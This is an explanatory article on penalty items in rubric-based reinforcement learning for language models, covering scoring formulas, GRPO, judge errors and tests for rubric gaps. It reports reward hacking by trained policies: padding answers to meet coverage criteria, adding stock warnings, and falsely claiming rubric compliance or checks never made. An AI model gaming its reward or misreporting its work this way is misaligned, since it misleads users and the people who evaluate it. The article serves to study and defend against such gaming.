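# Penalty items in grading rubrics as a defense against gamed answers

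## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what a penalty item does

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and researchers now use them to grade the answers of large language models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. In their definition, a rubric's criteria are written in plain language, have an explicit structure, divide into independent units, and allow another grader to reproduce the result.

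Researchers can also use a rubric to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the kind of answer that gets a higher reward. For mathematics or code, a program can compute the reward by checking the final result or running tests. No program can do that for a medical explanation or a legal memo, so a second language model, called the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion in the rubric. A formula then turns these verdicts into the reward.

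Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the method to medicine and science. A large model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and a smaller model trained on the resulting scores. They tested the medical policy on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria. Their best version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a policy whose judge had simply rated answers from 1 to 10. (In that version the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating; a second version added up the verdicts, and did somewhat less well.)

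Most criteria in such rubrics are coverage items, which earn points when something is present in the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a typical one: "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". Under coverage items alone, a policy can raise its reward by adding material, with almost no risk of lowering it. A penalty item lowers the reward when an unwanted feature is present, such as a false statement or a dangerous recommendation, so some of those additions reduce the reward.

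### From verdicts to a score

*MEDIC* (2024) reproduces the instructions for the HealthBench judge, which receives a conversation and one criterion at a time. The judge returns an explanation and a true-or-false value. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer meets all of them, but the answer doesn't have to include examples listed after "such as" or "including". If a criterion gives nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples of side effects of iron tablets, an answer that mentions only cramps still earns the points.

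Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print a version of the scoring rule as pseudocode: sum the points of all criteria that the answer meets, negative ones included, divide by the sum of the positive points only, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. In symbols:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

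Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. The divisor leaves out the penalty items, so an answer that meets every coverage item and commits no listed fault scores 1, however many penalty items the rubric contains.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Someone writes that they have taken ibuprofen every day for back pain, that their stomach now hurts, and asks what to do. The rubric has three coverage items and one penalty item:

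- +8: says that the ibuprofen may be causing the stomach pain
- +6: advises stopping the ibuprofen and asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller
- +6: names other possible causes of stomach pain, such as alcohol or an infection
- −8: recommends aspirin or naproxen as a replacement (both can harm the stomach much as ibuprofen does)

A two-sentence answer explains that ibuprofen often irritates the stomach, then tells the person to stop taking it and ask a pharmacist for a different kind of painkiller. It earns 8 + 6 = 14 of 20 points, a score of 0.70. If the answer also suggested taking naproxen in the meantime, the penalty item would take off 8 points and leave 6 of 20, or 0.30.

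The clip matters when penalties outweigh credit. Ravichandran and colleagues give four criteria for a question about a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed continues after treatment while the blood pressure falls. The answer they graded earned 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation. It missed 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help and 8 points for a specific dose, and it lost 10 points because it never directed the user to emergency help. Those four criteria sum to −3 out of 25, which the clip raises to 0. When each answer's score is clipped, further faults don't lower it once it has reached zero.

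Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score, whereas HealthBench clips only the average over all prompts. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) follows HealthBench, so a single answer can score below zero and pull the average down. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines its training reward without clipping.

### Coverage-seeking

A longer version of the two-sentence answer about ibuprofen adds a paragraph that lists alcohol, stress and bacterial infection as possible causes, claims that warm milk heals the stomach lining within days, and ends with a few sentences about the discovery of ibuprofen in the 1960s. The list of causes meets the remaining +6 item, and no criterion covers milk or history, so the score rises from 0.70 to 1.00. The person with the stomach ache gets a short list of causes, but also a false remedy and much more to read.

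Coverage-seeking means raising the rubric score by adding content likely to match some criterion, whether or not the answer improves. A policy can learn to do this without seeing the rubric, through many rounds of training in which answers that mentioned more scored higher. Summing the points encourages this, because points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on this kind of reward hacking, points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

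In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies on medical and science rubrics in which every weight was positive. Strong judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while those without it preferred the answers of the model before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence linking coverage items to these losses as correlational, so the items may not have caused them. According to *Eat Your Precision* (2026), Viswanathan and colleagues had earlier found that training on checklists produced wordy preambles, and had added general criteria against excessive or off-topic content.

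Length alone is a poor sign of coverage-seeking. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded long research reports from three commercial systems and found a moderate correlation between length and score for two of them, about 0.24 to 0.28. They attribute part of this correlation to real information, since a longer report can contain more of what the user needed.

### From the score to the policy

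A common training method for rubric rewards is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores them all. Training then computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

$$A_j = R_j - \bar{R}$$

Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, so that a group with nearly equal scores counts as much as one with a wide spread. The update makes answers more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An answer with a reward of 0.70 can therefore become more or less likely, depending on the other answers. The advantage applies to the whole answer. As Wang and colleagues note, one cannot tell from a single number at the end which decisions in the text earned it, so when the padded answer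 has a positive advantage, the sentence about milk becomes more likely along with the rest.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the ibuprofen question:

| | Short answer | Short answer, plus naproxen | Padded answer | Names the cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen may be the cause (+8) | met | met | met | met |
| Stop it and ask about another painkiller (+6) | met | met | met | not met |
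| Other possible causes (+6) | not met | not met | met | not met |
| Recommends aspirin or naproxen (−8) | not met | met | not met | not met |
| Reward | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Advantage (group mean 0.60) | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.20 |

The existing penalty item lowers the score of the naproxen answer, which would otherwise have tied with the short one. But training still reinforces the padded answer most strongly of the four. If the rubric's author adds a second penalty item, worth −8, for claiming that a food or drink heals the stomach lining, the padded answer falls to 0.60 and the group mean to 0.50. The short answer then has the largest advantage, at +0.20 compared with +0.10 for the padded answer. If the new item were worth −4 instead, the padded answer would score 0.80 and still rank first.

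Even at −8, the padded answer stays above the group mean because two other answers in the group score lower, so training still makes it somewhat more likely. A penalty can therefore rank the better answer first without eliminating the fault. How fast the fault disappears depends partly on the other answers the policy generates for the same prompt.

Rewards and advantages depend on the judge's verdicts, and in a small group one wrong verdict can change them a lot. Under the rubric with a single penalty item, if the judge wrongly decides that the answer naming only the cause also advises stopping the ibuprofen, that answer's reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the group mean rises to 0.675, and the answer's advantage moves from −0.20 to +0.025. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same effect in recorded training groups, where removing credit for absent content could reverse the sign of an advantage.

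Weak judges often make such errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1 percent of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9 percent. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were too lenient. In 37.1 percent of cases, it found a criterion met where the majority did not. On coverage items, a judge this lenient gives points for text that is merely close to the topic.

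### The faults that penalty items target

Penalty items mostly target five faults. Unsupported claims are those that neither a source nor established knowledge backs, such as the healing milk, or the "biomechanical proprioceptors" that *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, gives as an example of invented anatomy. Unsafe advice could injure a person who follows it; *MoveBench* includes the example of a recommendation to push through joint pain. Excess length is text beyond what the question needs, even if it is all true. Irrelevant content is about something the user neither asked about nor needs, like the history of ibuprofen. The fifth fault is claiming an action without performing it, as when an assistant writes that it has checked a drug database it never opened. Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in a trained policy, which received full marks for an answer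 that it declared "at least 7000 words long" and compliant with the rubric, though the answer lacked the required derivation.

A rubric's author can predict some faults more easily than others. A pharmacist could predict that some answers would suggest naproxen, but nobody would have predicted the claim about milk, and a penalty item about milk would catch no other faults. A broader item penalizing any unsupported claim would catch the milk claim too, but the judge would then have to decide what counts as support.

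### Where penalty items are in use

Penalty items are most visible in medical benchmarks. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, a reviewing physician reworded a −9 item because it contradicted a +5 item in the same rubric. The new wording is "recommends increasing caffeine beyond an appropriate range while breastfeeding". *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, sorts unwanted content into four tiers, from irrelevant statements up to dangerous recommendations such as an overdose. It checks for irrelevant statements separately, using a language model to compare the answer with all the positive criteria and flag anything extraneous.

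A negative weight does not always discourage padding, though. *JHealthBench-L* also reproduces two HealthBench items about leg cramps, worth −9 and −10, that apply when the answer *fails* to recommend medical care in certain circumstances. The policy avoids these omission penalties by writing more. The −10 item in the hemophilia case is another omission penalty. The leg-cramp penalties also mirror a +9 and a +10 item for the same advice, so the rubric scores one behavior twice. Counting negative weights will therefore make a rubric seem more resistant to coverage-seeking than it is.

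Sharma and colleagues' rubrics for research reports contain 2,593 criteria across 101 prompts, with weights from −5 to +5. The negative criteria target factual errors, irrelevance and verbosity. A weight of −1 is for "A minor issue, tangent, or stylistic weakness", while −4 and −5 are for errors that make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), which uses these rubrics, tells the judge that "satisfied" on a negative item means the fault is present, though in other rubrics it means the fault is absent.

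Professional rubrics contain some of the most specific penalty items. *PRBench* has 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with criteria weighted from −10 to +10. One negative criterion is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which covers corporate spin-offs in US tax law and is irrelevant to the prompt. Another penalizes any answer that mentions the case State v. Gerring in response to a question about a New Hampshire client charged with wiretapping for recording a police officer. A judge can check either item by looking for a name in the text, but an answer that discusses a different irrelevant statute or cites a different irrelevant case loses no points under these items.

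## Testing whether a rubric pays for added material

An author who starts by writing penalty items has to guess which faults the rubric currently rewards. Three checks can replace much of that guessing. The author can sort the criteria by what the judge must look for, which requires only the rubric. The author can also compare judges who see the rubric with judges who don't, which requires a policy trained on that rubric. The third check is to edit answers and score them again, which requires only the judge, so the author can do it before any training.

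### Sorting the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, a large public collection of rubrics that other language models wrote. Presence-based criteria are coverage items. An absence-based criterion asks the judge to confirm that the answer's claims are true or that the answer doesn't contain something unwanted. Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted HealthBench's criteria the same way, using the absolute value of each negative item's weight. The table shows each category's share of the total weight, with shortened examples.

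| Category | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a disease | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Entity enumeration | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a healthcare provider before acting | 8.4% | 18.6% |
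| Style and communication | Uses language a layperson can understand | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| *All presence-based* | | *90.2%* | *76.1%* |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| *All absence-based* | | *8.6%* | *22.5%* |

Some imbalance is hard to avoid, because a clinician can list the facts that belong in an answer, but nobody can list every way an answer could be false or irrelevant.

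The 90.2 percent figure somewhat overstates how much of the reward a policy can earn by adding text. Making an answer longer does not make its language plainer, for instance. Without the style category, presence-based criteria still account for about 79 percent of RubricHub's weight.

Omission penalties belong with the coverage items, even though their points are negative. When they are grouped this way, all 35 points in the four criteria for the hemophilia patient depend on adding text, instead of 25. Some criteria both ask for one thing and forbid another. *Eat Your Precision* counts these as absence-based, but splitting each one into two items gives a more accurate count.

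A large share for absence-based criteria doesn't make a rubric safe, either. In the ibuprofen rubric, the penalty item accounts for 8 of 28 points, or 29 percent, which is more than HealthBench's share. The padded answer with the false claim about milk still scored 1.00, because the only penalty item was about aspirin and naproxen. So whoever sorts the criteria should also record which faults the absence-based items cover.

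### Comparing judges with and without the rubric

A rubric made up almost entirely of coverage items can still produce good answers if users need the material it asks for. To check whether they do, the rubric's author can show the same pairs of answers to judges who have the rubric and to judges who don't.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model they trained on about 12,500 medical prompts. The training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of the two they used. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. In the comparison without the rubric, each judge received every pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

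The same three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On 432 prompts, a majority picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the majority chose the trained model's answer with the rubric and the untrained model's answer without it.

Ratings from the judges without the rubric show where the trained model did worse. The last column gives the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

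| | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Over the same training, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained model satisfied 42.5 percent of the presence-based criteria by weight, up 14.9 points, while its result on absence-based criteria fell 2.0 points to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, but the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. A rubric author who sees this pattern should suspect that the model is adding stock warnings and that the points for disclaimers do little to make answers safer.

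The same strong models judged the answers with and without the rubric. If only the training judge had preferred the trained answers, its mistakes in applying the criteria could have explained the result. But the strong judges favored the trained answers when they used the rubric and rated them worse when they didn't, which points to a gap in the rubric itself.

The effect was weaker on HealthBench. In 237 of 718 decided cases (33 percent), a majority of the judges with the rubric chose the trained answer while a majority of those without it chose the untrained one, compared with 70 percent on RubricHub. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more even mix of criteria. That mix could affect the judges who had the rubric, but it can't explain the milder ratings from those without it, because they never saw HealthBench's criteria and the policy hadn't trained on them.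 A more likely reason is that the policy padded its answers less on these prompts, where they grew only from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

The link between coverage items and worse answers is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training, answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer satisfied. This is consistent with a policy that makes more claims at a similar error rate, but the study didn't test the cause by training with a rebalanced rubric, and it ran each set-up only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up the points than to which criteria the rubric contains.

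*Eat Your Precision* repeated the comparison with the same base model, medical prompts from the same collection and the same instructions for the rubric-free judge, but with a different training judge. The policy trained on coverage won only 3.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained model. Its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and satisfaction rose 15.0 points on presence-based criteria and fell 3.2 on absence-based ones. On HealthBench prompts it won 7.1 percent, so the milder HealthBench result does not always hold on that benchmark. The two studies share so much of their set-up, though, that the repeat is weak evidence about other models or subjects.

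*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a broader test, with a different base model, two judges from different model families and four subjects. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they decided. In creative and practical writing, both almost always preferred the trained one. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90 percent of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1 percent. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the science answers for redundancy alone, it passed at most 1 percent of the trained model's answers, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's. In its overall preferences, it had evidently treated completeness as worth the extra length. A rubric author who asks one judge for one overall preference could therefore miss padding that separate ratings from judges of more than one family would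 reveal.

The rubric-free judges' instructions also affect the result. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to count specific false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that coverage items encourage. The instructions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also mention unnecessary length. A rubric's author should decide what users need from an answer and write the instructions to match before looking at any comparison.

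The trial run can be short. In medical training runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy's score on a separate set of physician-written criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so a 50-step run would have shown most of the decline.

### Editing answers and watching the reward

Longer answers can score higher even when a rubric doesn't reward length, so an author with no trained policy can be misled by comparing the lengths and scores of existing answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the median rank correlation between length and score within a single question was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. Across writers, the link disappeared. One model's answers ran to about 230 characters and another's to about 520, yet their mean scores were 0.875 and 0.868. The answers that covered more criteria happened to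 be longer, and the judges were crediting the criteria.

Editing an answer avoids this problem because it changes only one thing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Each edit imitated something that trained policies do, and the judge scored the answer before and after the edit. Rewards here range from 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Mean change in reward |
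|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase is the control because rewording should not affect the score. It shifted the score by about one point, so an author can expect a change of about that size from rewording alone. The gain from naming an item is much larger, with an interval from 5.9 to 8.7 points.

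If naming an item raises the reward a lot, the policy can meet coverage items with a bare mention. In the ibuprofen rubric, for example, adding "alcohol can also cause this" to the short answer could earn 6 of the 20 points, though the person learns nothing about whether alcohol is causing their pain. An author can fix some of this without adding a penalty item, by rewriting the coverage item to ask for an explanation of how to tell the causes apart. The science rubrics in the same study suggest that this works. They ask for things like deriving a threshold energy from a stated physical quantity, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine.

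By contrast, adding the needless test raises the score by only 0.3, which is less than the shift from a paraphrase. The rubric in effect neither rewards nor penalizes a recommendation that could harm the patient. This result is the strongest reason to add a penalty item, because no existing criterion forbids the test and rewriting the coverage items would not change that.

Deleting the key recommendation should lower the score a lot, but it lowered it by only 0.9 points (or about 2, with the paraphrase as the baseline). One reason is that the medical rubrics have around 30 criteria each, which dilutes the effect of any one of them. In the rubric for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the weights add up to 233 and listing the urgent warning signs is worth 10, so an answer that leaves them out loses about 4 points out of 100. If the effects of the edits add up, an answer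 that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains more than 6 points.

Penalties on added text can't fix this, because the answer's fault is an omission. The rubric's author has to give the key advice more weight or write a cancelling condition that voids other credit when the advice is absent. It is worth first reading the judge's verdicts on a few of the edited answers, because deleting a sentence also leaves the score unchanged if the original answer had already failed the criterion or repeated the advice further down.

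*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extends the test to other subjects and adds another edit, which inserts correct and relevant material that no criterion required. A separate judge checked whether each answer contained only useful material, without repetition. The last column shows how far the pass rate on that check fell after this edit.

| Subject | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Fall in redundancy pass rate |
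|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 25.0 points |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 33.6 points |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 37.5 points |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 31.9 points |

Every rubric gave points for the extra material, including the science rubrics, where just naming an item earned nothing. Stricter coverage items can stop a policy from collecting points for bare mentions, but it can still gain points by elaborating. Placement made little difference. On 35 medical prompts where the researchers could compare additions of similar size, the material earned 41.4 points at the end of the answer and 40.3 when woven into the text. Someone testing a rubric can therefore append the material instead of rewriting the answer around it.

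A rubric that rewards added material does not necessarily make the trained policy's answers worse. In the writing row, the rubrics gave 18.9 points for unrequested material, yet both rubric-free judges strongly preferred the trained policy. The edit test measures only what the rubric rewards. Training and a rubric-free comparison are needed to determine whether the policy will follow that incentive far enough to make its answers worse.

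Rubric authors can choose edits that match the faults they worry about. *PReMISE* (2026), which has a language model write bad answers meant to score well on a given rubric, lists several strategies that can be used as edits. These include adding detailed but off-topic information, citing invented statistics or nonexistent experts, hiding thin content behind headings and bullet points, and mixing correct statements with subtle errors. To test for claims about actions never performed, an author could insert a sentence saying that the assistant has checked the patient's records. If an edit doesn't lower the reward, the rubric has no working defense against that fault in those answers.

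All of these edits depend on someone thinking of the fault beforehand. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One language model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and a different model grades it against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, the first model checks that the defect is real and serious and then revises the rubric, taking a separate role for each step. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until a revision adds a check on the location.

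Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality by how often it scored the better of two answers higher. Their rubrics did so 77.1 percent of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote in a single attempt. When they kept the trial answers but stopped asking for answers that cheat the rubric, the figure was 72.8 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from looking for answers that cheat.

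Finding a gap in a rubric doesn't determine how much reward the policy should lose once the gap is closed. Yang and colleagues require only that the flawed answer score below full marks after the revision. Their criteria all carry equal weight, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia could still score 0.9 under a revised rubric with ten criteria.

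## Writing a penalty item that a judge can apply

Once an author knows which fault a rubric lets through, they must write a sentence about it that a judge can mark true or false. The author chooses whether the weight is positive or negative and, separately, whether the sentence is true of answers that contain something or of answers that lack it. The table shows the four combinations, with examples for the ibuprofen question.

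| | True when the answer contains something | True when the answer lacks something |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive weight** | Credit for presence: "names other possible causes of stomach pain" (+6) | Credit for avoidance: "does not recommend aspirin or naproxen" (+8) |
| **Negative weight** | Deduction for presence: "recommends aspirin or naproxen" (−8) | Deduction for omission: "does not say to see a doctor if the pain gets worse" (−5) |

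A rubric item can work against padding only if a policy satisfies it by leaving something out. Items that give credit for including something, or deduct points for omitting it, don't qualify because a policy can satisfy them by writing more. That leaves items that give credit for avoiding something and items that deduct points for including it. Of these, only the deduction has a negative weight.

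### Omission penalties

Suppose the author adds the −5 item about seeing a doctor to the original ibuprofen rubric. The two-sentence answer doesn't mention seeing a doctor, so its score drops from 14 out of 20 (0.70) to 9 out of 20 (0.45). Adding one sentence, "See a doctor if the pain gets worse", raises the score by 0.25, back to 0.70.

If the author had written the same advice as a +5 coverage item, the positive points would add up to 25, and the extra sentence would raise the answer's score from 0.56 to 0.76, a gain of only 0.20. The gain is larger with the omission penalty because HealthBench's formula leaves negative weights out of the divisor.

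An omission penalty can push an unclipped score below zero, which may suit advice that is dangerous to leave out. But a policy can avoid the penalty by ending every answer with the same stock warning.

### Deducting for a fault or paying for its absence

The two kinds of item that discourage added text are closer than they look. In the reward formula that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, an item with a negative weight pays the size of that weight whenever the fault is absent. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive weights, $N$ the combined size of the deductions, and $R$ the unclipped score under HealthBench's formula. Paying for avoidance changes the score to

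$$R' = \frac{P R + N}{P + N}$$

For any one prompt, $P$ and $N$ are fixed, so credit for avoidance keeps the answers in the same order and shrinks the gaps between their scores to $P/(P+N)$ of their original size. In the original ibuprofen rubric, $P$ is 20 and $N$ is 8. The short answer's score rises from 0.70 to 0.79, and the score of the version that adds naproxen rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are the same with or without this credit. If it doesn't, the credit gives the policy a weaker signal.

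Giving credit for avoiding faults, instead of deducting points for committing them, also raises an empty answer's score from 0 to 0.29. Scores are therefore hard to compare across papers that use different methods. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one set of HealthBench answers from their untrained model at 0.212 with deductions and 0.474 with credit for avoidance. Training then raised the score with deductions by 0.096 and the score with credit by only 0.065.

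### Getting the sign right

To turn a deduction into credit for avoidance, an author has to change the sentence and the scoring program together. Otherwise the rubric pays for the fault. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues released show how easily the two can come apart. Their medical and science datasets have about 42,000 items labeled "Pitfall", roughly one per question, and the printed example from each dataset includes a pitfall with a weight of −1:

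- Science: the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that Ksp values, which describe how far ionic compounds dissolve, directly determine the solubility of boric acid, which is not ionic.
- Medicine: the answer "does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's acidosis too fast, if it recommends the full calculated dose of bicarbonate.

A good science answer avoids the assumption, so a judge who reads literally marks the science item as met. A good medical answer mentions the risks, so the same judge marks the medical item as not met. The sign convention determines how the program scores these verdicts. In HealthBench, "met" means the fault is present, so the program applies the negative weight when the judge returns "met". Under the opposite convention, "met" means the answer avoided the fault, so the program applies the weight when the judge returns "not met".

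| | Science item | Medical item |
|---|---|---|
| Literal verdict on a good answer | met | not met |
| Points if "met" means the fault is present | −1 | 0 |
| Points if "met" means the answer avoided the fault | 0 | −1 |

A good answer should lose no points on either item, but under each convention it loses a point on one of them. An answer with the fault loses nothing on that item, so training would push the policy toward the fault.

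In the version of their method that adds up verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues dealt with this by wording pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and giving each a weight of +0.9, so a response earns credit for avoiding them. Each pitfall also counts for much more than it would as a deduction. In both printed examples, 0.9 is 17 percent of the total weight, whereas a deduction of 1 would be between 4 and 5 percent of the positive points.

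The fix works only if the item's wording changes. If the medical item kept its printed wording with a weight of +0.9, an answer would gain points for leaving out the risks.

The medical item has two other problems. It penalizes an omission, and its condition is hard to apply. If an answer recommends a safe partial dose and says nothing about overcorrection, the judge has to guess whether an item about the full dose applies. It would be clearer to deduct points for something the answer says, such as "recommends giving the full 780 mEq of bicarbonate in the first four hours". Another item in the same rubric already awards 4 points for explaining why the first dose should be partial.

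The judge needs to know the convention too. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges that some criteria describe something undesirable, and that the verdict should depend on whether the answer fits the description, not on whether it is good. In one of their examples, the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, so the right verdict is "false". A judge who took "true" to mean "good" would answer "true", and the program would deduct points for concision.

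*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite convention for questions about images. Its pitfalls have weights of −1 or −2, but a verdict of 1 always means that the answer avoided the fault. This convention is just as sound if whoever writes the items follows it. The core instructions for the model that wrote these rubrics define a pitfall only as "a common mistake or hallucination that should be avoided". A model could follow that by describing either the mistake or an answer that avoids it, so the instructions should specify which.

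The convention also matters when the judge fails to return a verdict. Many programs would record a failed call as 0, which would mean no fault in HealthBench but a violation in *V-Rubrics*. Tian and colleagues therefore made an exception for pitfalls, where a failed call does not count as a violation.

An author can catch most sign mistakes by testing each penalty item with two answers that are identical except that one contains the fault, and running both through the finished program. If the faulty answer doesn't score lower by the intended amount, the wording, the judge's instructions or the program is wrong.

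### What the judge has to find

A judge can mark a coverage item as met after finding one sentence, such as advice to stop taking ibuprofen. To rule out a penalty item, such as recommending naproxen, the judge has to read the whole answer, and then has no sentence to cite as evidence.

Wang and colleagues made one of their judges quote supporting text before giving credit on criteria about content, and they checked that each quotation appeared in the answer. The same safeguard works for an item that deducts points for a fault, because the judge can quote the faulty sentence, such as one that recommends naproxen. If the item instead gives credit for avoiding the fault, the judge has nothing to quote. This is a good reason to prefer a deduction when the fault would appear in a particular sentence.

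Credit for avoidance may also be easier to claim falsely. In one of the training runs by Wang and colleagues, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of answers at step 600 for language such as claims to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The rubrics in that run had only positive weights. If a criterion rewards an answer for containing no false statements, a line such as "The argument is factual" may be the only text that directly addresses the criterion, and a careless judge could accept it.

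Many penalty items also require the judge to know what is true. One HealthBench item applies when an answer "places a form of hormonal contraception under a category of non-hormonal contraception". The judge needs to know which methods contain hormones, so the item could list them: the pill, patch, ring, implant, injection and hormonal coil. In *V-Rubrics*, items must include the relevant facts because the judge sees the answer and the criterion but not the image. Its rubric-writing instructions therefore rule out "clearly states what the chart shows" and call for the content itself, such as a rise in revenue of 80 percent in February. A matching penalty item would be "states that revenue fell in February".

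Other words need a clear limit on what they cover. Two careful judges can disagree about whether a sentence is "irrelevant", because some background helps a reader and some doesn't. These rewrites for the ibuprofen question replace a general complaint with something a judge can find in the text.

| Vague item | What the judge would have to settle | Narrower item |
|---|---|---|
| Contains inaccurate medical information | Whether every claim is true | States that a food or drink heals the stomach lining |
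| Gives unsafe advice | How much risk is too much | Tells the person to keep taking ibuprofen every day |
| Contains irrelevant information | Where useful background ends | Includes a sentence about the history of ibuprofen |
| Is overly verbose | How long the answer should be | Gives the same piece of advice more than once |

If a rubric author can't predict the fault well enough to write a narrow penalty item, they can still write a broad one that includes a test. For irrelevance, the item might be "includes a sentence that would not change what this person does or watches for".

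Judges' known mistakes suggest further precautions. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three stronger judges refused it. In 32.9 percent, the criterion had several required parts and the training judge accepted one but skipped another. In 21.1 percent, it matched only the general topic, and in 17.9 percent, it inferred a claim that the answer never made. The weaker training judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger training judge, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same.

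All of these cases come from rubrics with positive weights, where the mistakes give an answer too much credit. If an item deducts points for something an answer contains, the same mistakes would take points from good answers. A judge that matches only the topic could apply the penalty "recommends aspirin or naproxen" to an answer that warns against both. The rubric writer can guard against this by adding "a warning against them does not count" to the item.

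An answer has to meet every part of a HealthBench criterion, which causes problems when one item combines several faults. A deduction for being "repetitive and off-topic" doesn't apply to an answer that is only repetitive, and an answer that is on-topic but wordy gets no credit for being "concise and on-topic." Giving each fault its own item avoids both problems.

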